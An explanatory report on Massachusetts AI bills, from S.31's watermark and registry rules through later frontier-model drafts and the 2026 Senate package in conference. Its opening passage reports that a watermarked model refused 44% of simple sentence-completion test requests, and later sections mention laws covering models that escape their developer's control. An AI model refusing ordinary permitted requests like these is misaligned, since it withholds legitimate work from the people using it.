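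Without a detector, outsiders struggle to tell whether a model even has a watermark. Desyatirikov tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, by asking it to copy a sentence and finish it with one of four words. A watermark should tilt that choice depending on the preceding tokens. None of his first ten set-ups detected a watermark, although the same test worked on a model he had watermarked himself. A redesigned test found a much larger tilt in Fable than in two related models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. An unmarked model from another developer also showed a tilt as large as Fable's. After Anthropic began watermarking the two related models, one of them developed a similar tilt and refused no requests, which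 makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

The Massachusetts attorney general would have had the same difficulty enforcing S.31. The bill required companies to describe their model's design when they registered, but not to hand over a watermark key or a detector. To find out whether a company had complied, the attorney general would have had to require one of these by regulation or demand it in an investigation.

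## What the committee did with the bill, and what its sponsor proposed next

The Senate referred S.31 to the joint committee on 16 February 2023. The House concurred the same day, agreeing only on where to send the bill. The committee set a hearing date almost five months later, on 5 July, according to FastDemocracy's copy of the Massachusetts Legislature's action log. Senator Adam Gomez signed on five days after that. LegiScan's *Drafted with the help of ChatGPT to regulate generative artificial intelligence models* (2023) lists two sponsors, both Democrats, so Gomez was the only one to join Finegold.

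The committee heard the bill, along with others, on the afternoon of 13 July. The next entry in the log, dated 28 December, is "Accompanied a new draft, see S2539".

### The new draft

A Massachusetts joint committee can recommend a bill as filed, recommend against it, or write a new draft, which can replace several bills at once. S.2539, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2023), was a new draft that replaced thirteen bills. Finegold had filed S.31 and two of the others, one on data breaches and one on responding to cyberattacks. Most of the other ten also dealt with computer security or the state's own computer systems. S.31 was the only one of the thirteen whose official description mentioned artificial intelligence.

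The committee "reported favorably" on S.2539, meaning that it recommended the new draft to the Senate. It reported favorably on S.31 only in the sense that S.31 was one of the bills behind that draft, and it never recommended Finegold's own text.

S.2539 is 45 pages long, compared with four for S.31, and much of it is about cybersecurity. It would have required every state, county and municipal employee to take yearly security training. It would also have created a board to write a state cybersecurity code, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for violations. The board could have set minimum standards on eleven subjects, one of which was AI.

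The main AI provision was a separate section 17, on automated decision systems. These are programs that aid or replace human decisions, such as software that ranks applicants for public housing. A second board, with 21 members, would have surveyed the use of these systems by government and private organisations, reported every year and written rules for the systems.

This idea looks like the commission on automated government decisions in H.64 and S.33, and does not seem to have come from S.31. EPIC and the ACLU of Massachusetts had supported H.64 and S.33 that July. Neither is among the thirteen bills the committee listed, but the new draft reserved a seat on the board for the ACLU's state director.

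### What survived of the text

Three of S.31's six operating standards reappear in section 17, in the same order and in almost the same words:

- S.31 required "reasonable security measures" to protect the data of individuals used to train a model. S.2539 has "security measures to protect that data of individuals" used in training.
- Both texts call for informed consent from individuals before anyone collects, uses or discloses their data. S.2539 adds "sharing" to the list and lets the board define informed consent.
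- Both call for deleting or de-identifying data "no longer needed for the intended purpose" of the system, although S.2539 also mentions the purpose of the training data.

The match is too close to be a coincidence. If ChatGPT wrote any of these clauses for Finegold, some of its wording went into the committee's draft.

S.31 would have required companies to comply with these clauses once the chapter took effect. S.2539 made them subjects for the board to regulate, so an organisation would have had no duty to obtain consent under section 17 until the board wrote a rule.

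The draft also covered different organisations from S.31, which applied to companies anywhere that operated large generative models. Section 17 of the draft applied to government bodies and to "any entity within the commonwealth" that used an automated decision system. It would have covered a hospital in Worcester that used software to decide which patients to see first, even if the software was small and generated no text, but probably not a company in California whose chatbot wrote a student's essay.

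Two of the changes dealt with weaknesses in S.31. The draft put the consent clause under a heading about training data, which is close to the limit CCIA had requested. An email provider could have scanned a stranger's message for spam without consent, as long as it didn't also train a system on it. The draft also settled how to count violations. Each carried a fine of up to $1,000, and each day counted as a separate offence, so a 30-day breach could have brought fines of up to $30,000. As in S.31, the attorney general could have sued under section 4 of chapter 93A.

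The committee left out the one-billion-parameter threshold, the registration duty and public registry, the watermark and its alternative, the companies' own risk assessments, and the disclaimer about ChatGPT. Its version still addressed discrimination, but in new wording that would have required government bodies to check whether their systems affected some groups unfairly.

Senator Michael Moore, who signed the report for the committee, listed the thirteen bills but gave no reasons for these choices. The committee may have been following CCIA's advice to study AI first, since the board's work included a survey. It could just as well have been assembling a cybersecurity bill and had room for one section on AI. The public record does not show which explanation is right, or whether the hearing changed anyone's mind.

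S.2539 went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, which reviews bills that would cost the state money. The last entry in its history, dated 31 December 2024, is "No further action taken".

Two weeks later, on 15 January 2025, Moore filed S.49 under the same title. A note in the Massachusetts Legislature's text of the bill refers to S.2539. S.49 again proposed a cybersecurity board with power to set standards on AI, but its official description mentions only training for public employees.

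### Rhode Island's version

More of S.31 reappeared in another state. On 19 April 2023, while S.31 was still waiting for its hearing, three Rhode Island representatives introduced H 6286, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Commercial Law* (2023). It has the same statement of purpose, threshold, loose definition of "parameter", six standards and registry as S.31, and the same choice between a watermark and an authentication process.

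H 6286 differs from S.31 mostly at the end. It would have taken effect on 1 September 2023, with registrations due within 90 days, by 30 November. It ties that deadline to the effective date of the chapter rather than the act, which removes an ambiguity in S.31. But it lets the attorney general "bring an action against a person" without naming a law that sets out the remedies, so CCIA's complaint about vague remedies would have been fair against this bill.

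H 6286 also has no disclaimer or other indication that ChatGPT helped write the Massachusetts text, though it names ChatGPT as an example of what it would regulate. The bill went to the Rhode Island House committee on innovation, internet and technology, the last step shown on its printed text.

### Finegold's later bills

On 17 January 2025, Finegold filed his next major AI proposal, S.37, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*. The bill had little in common with S.31. It focused on the developers of the most expensive models and on disasters those models might cause.

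Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly, which Finegold called a "killswitch" in his summary for the Massachusetts Legislature's website. S.37 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and required an outside investigator to check the developer's compliance every year.

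The penalties were much larger than S.31's maximum of $5,000 per violation. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have owed 5 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 15 per cent for a later violation. If that computing cost $200 million, the penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million.

One clause slightly resembles the watermark requirement, though its purpose was to establish responsibility for a disaster rather than to catch students who used a chatbot. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

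In October 2025 the joint committee again replaced Finegold's bill with a new draft, S.2630, but this time the draft covered the same subject and replaced no other bill. S.2630 closely followed a law that California had enacted the month before and took its name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It relied mainly on disclosure instead of the shutdown capability, the ban on risky releases and the yearly investigation. A large developer would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the attorney general.

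S.2630 went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee, where S.2539 had died. Legilist's *promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) shows no action after the referral on 16 October.

The proposal then moved into a larger bill, a $575.4 million economic development package that the Senate took up in July 2026. Finegold was the Senate chair of the economic development committee. Section 106 of the package, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178*, contains a revised version of the S.2630 rules. The Senate passed the package just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate's press release, *Economic Development Bill* (2026), is dated 23 July.

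During the debate the Senate adopted an amendment from Senator Rush, printed as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The amendment added the independent reviews that became the most disputed part of the proposal.

| | S.31 (2023) | S.37 (January 2025) | S.2630 (October 2025) | Senate package (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Operators of models with at least 1 billion parameters | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds as S.2630 |
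| Main harms | Discrimination, plagiarism, misuse of personal data and other foreseeable risks | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or a model's own conduct | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | At least 50 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Who checks | The company | An outside investigator, every year | The company, which must describe how it uses outside assessors | An outside auditor every year, and independent evaluators at least every 120 days |

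The new thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, instead of the number of parameters. GPT-3 has 175 times as many parameters as S.31 required, but the Senate's rules would not cover it, because OpenAI trained it with roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about one three-hundredth of the 2026 threshold. The accounting firm that ran a downloaded copy of Gemma 4 would have no duties either, because the rules apply to whoever trained the model.

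The harms covered changed just as much. The 2026 provisions apply only to incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. They would not help a teacher who suspects that a student's essay was written by AI, or a person whose forum posts were used to train a model without consent. Other parts of the package address some other harms, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

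S.31 relied on the companies' own risk assessments. Under Rush's amendment, a large developer would have to publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. It would have to engage an independent evaluator within 30 days of each report and, in any case, undergo an evaluation at least every 120 days. If a developer published a report on 1 March, the next would be due by 28 August, so evaluators might well examine the first report twice.

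The evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and would publish their findings. A developer could pay them at market rates but could not make payment depend on the result. Evaluators who want to be hired again would still face some pressure. To reduce that pressure, the amendment would have the attorney general look into public or pooled funding.

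The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Rush's amendment did not add a missed evaluation to the violations that carry these penalties. The attorney general might therefore have to argue that the developer had failed to publish a required document, since the developer must link to the evaluator's report on its website. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, notes that the state could not use the evaluator's findings to halt AI development.

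Finegold kept a few elements of S.31. The attorney general is still the main enforcer, and companies must still assess risks and tell the state about their models. The later texts handle confidentiality more carefully than S.31 did. The 2026 provisions let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and they exempt developers' incident reports from the public records law.

At an Axios event in September 2026, he still argued that AI laws were properly the federal government's job rather than the states', but said that states like Massachusetts would keep acting until Congress passed one, as Moberg (2026) reports in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*. The Senate's text makes some allowance for this view, since a developer could meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that the attorney general had recognised as equivalent.

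Anthropic has endorsed the Senate's provisions. Its head of North American government affairs said at the same event, which Anthropic sponsored, that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework". OpenAI objects that the frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the same dangers. It wants states to follow Illinois, which requires only a yearly compliance audit.

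### In conference

The House passed its own version of the package by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July 2026, without the rules for large AI developers. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, a House amendment, had proposed a chapter with the same name as the Senate's. Since 30 July, a conference committee of three senators, including Finegold, and three representatives has been trying to agree on one text.

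The six negotiators had not agreed by 3 December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). One of them, Representative Michlewitz, who chairs House Ways and Means, said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in conference. His Senate counterpart, Rodrigues, was optimistic.

The negotiators would once have faced a deadline at the end of July, but new rules let legislators hold formal sessions on conference bills after that date, as Healy (2026) explains in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*. Bills still unfinished when the session ends on 5 January 2027 will die. Governor Maura Healey, whose original proposal did not include the AI rules, would also have to accept them.
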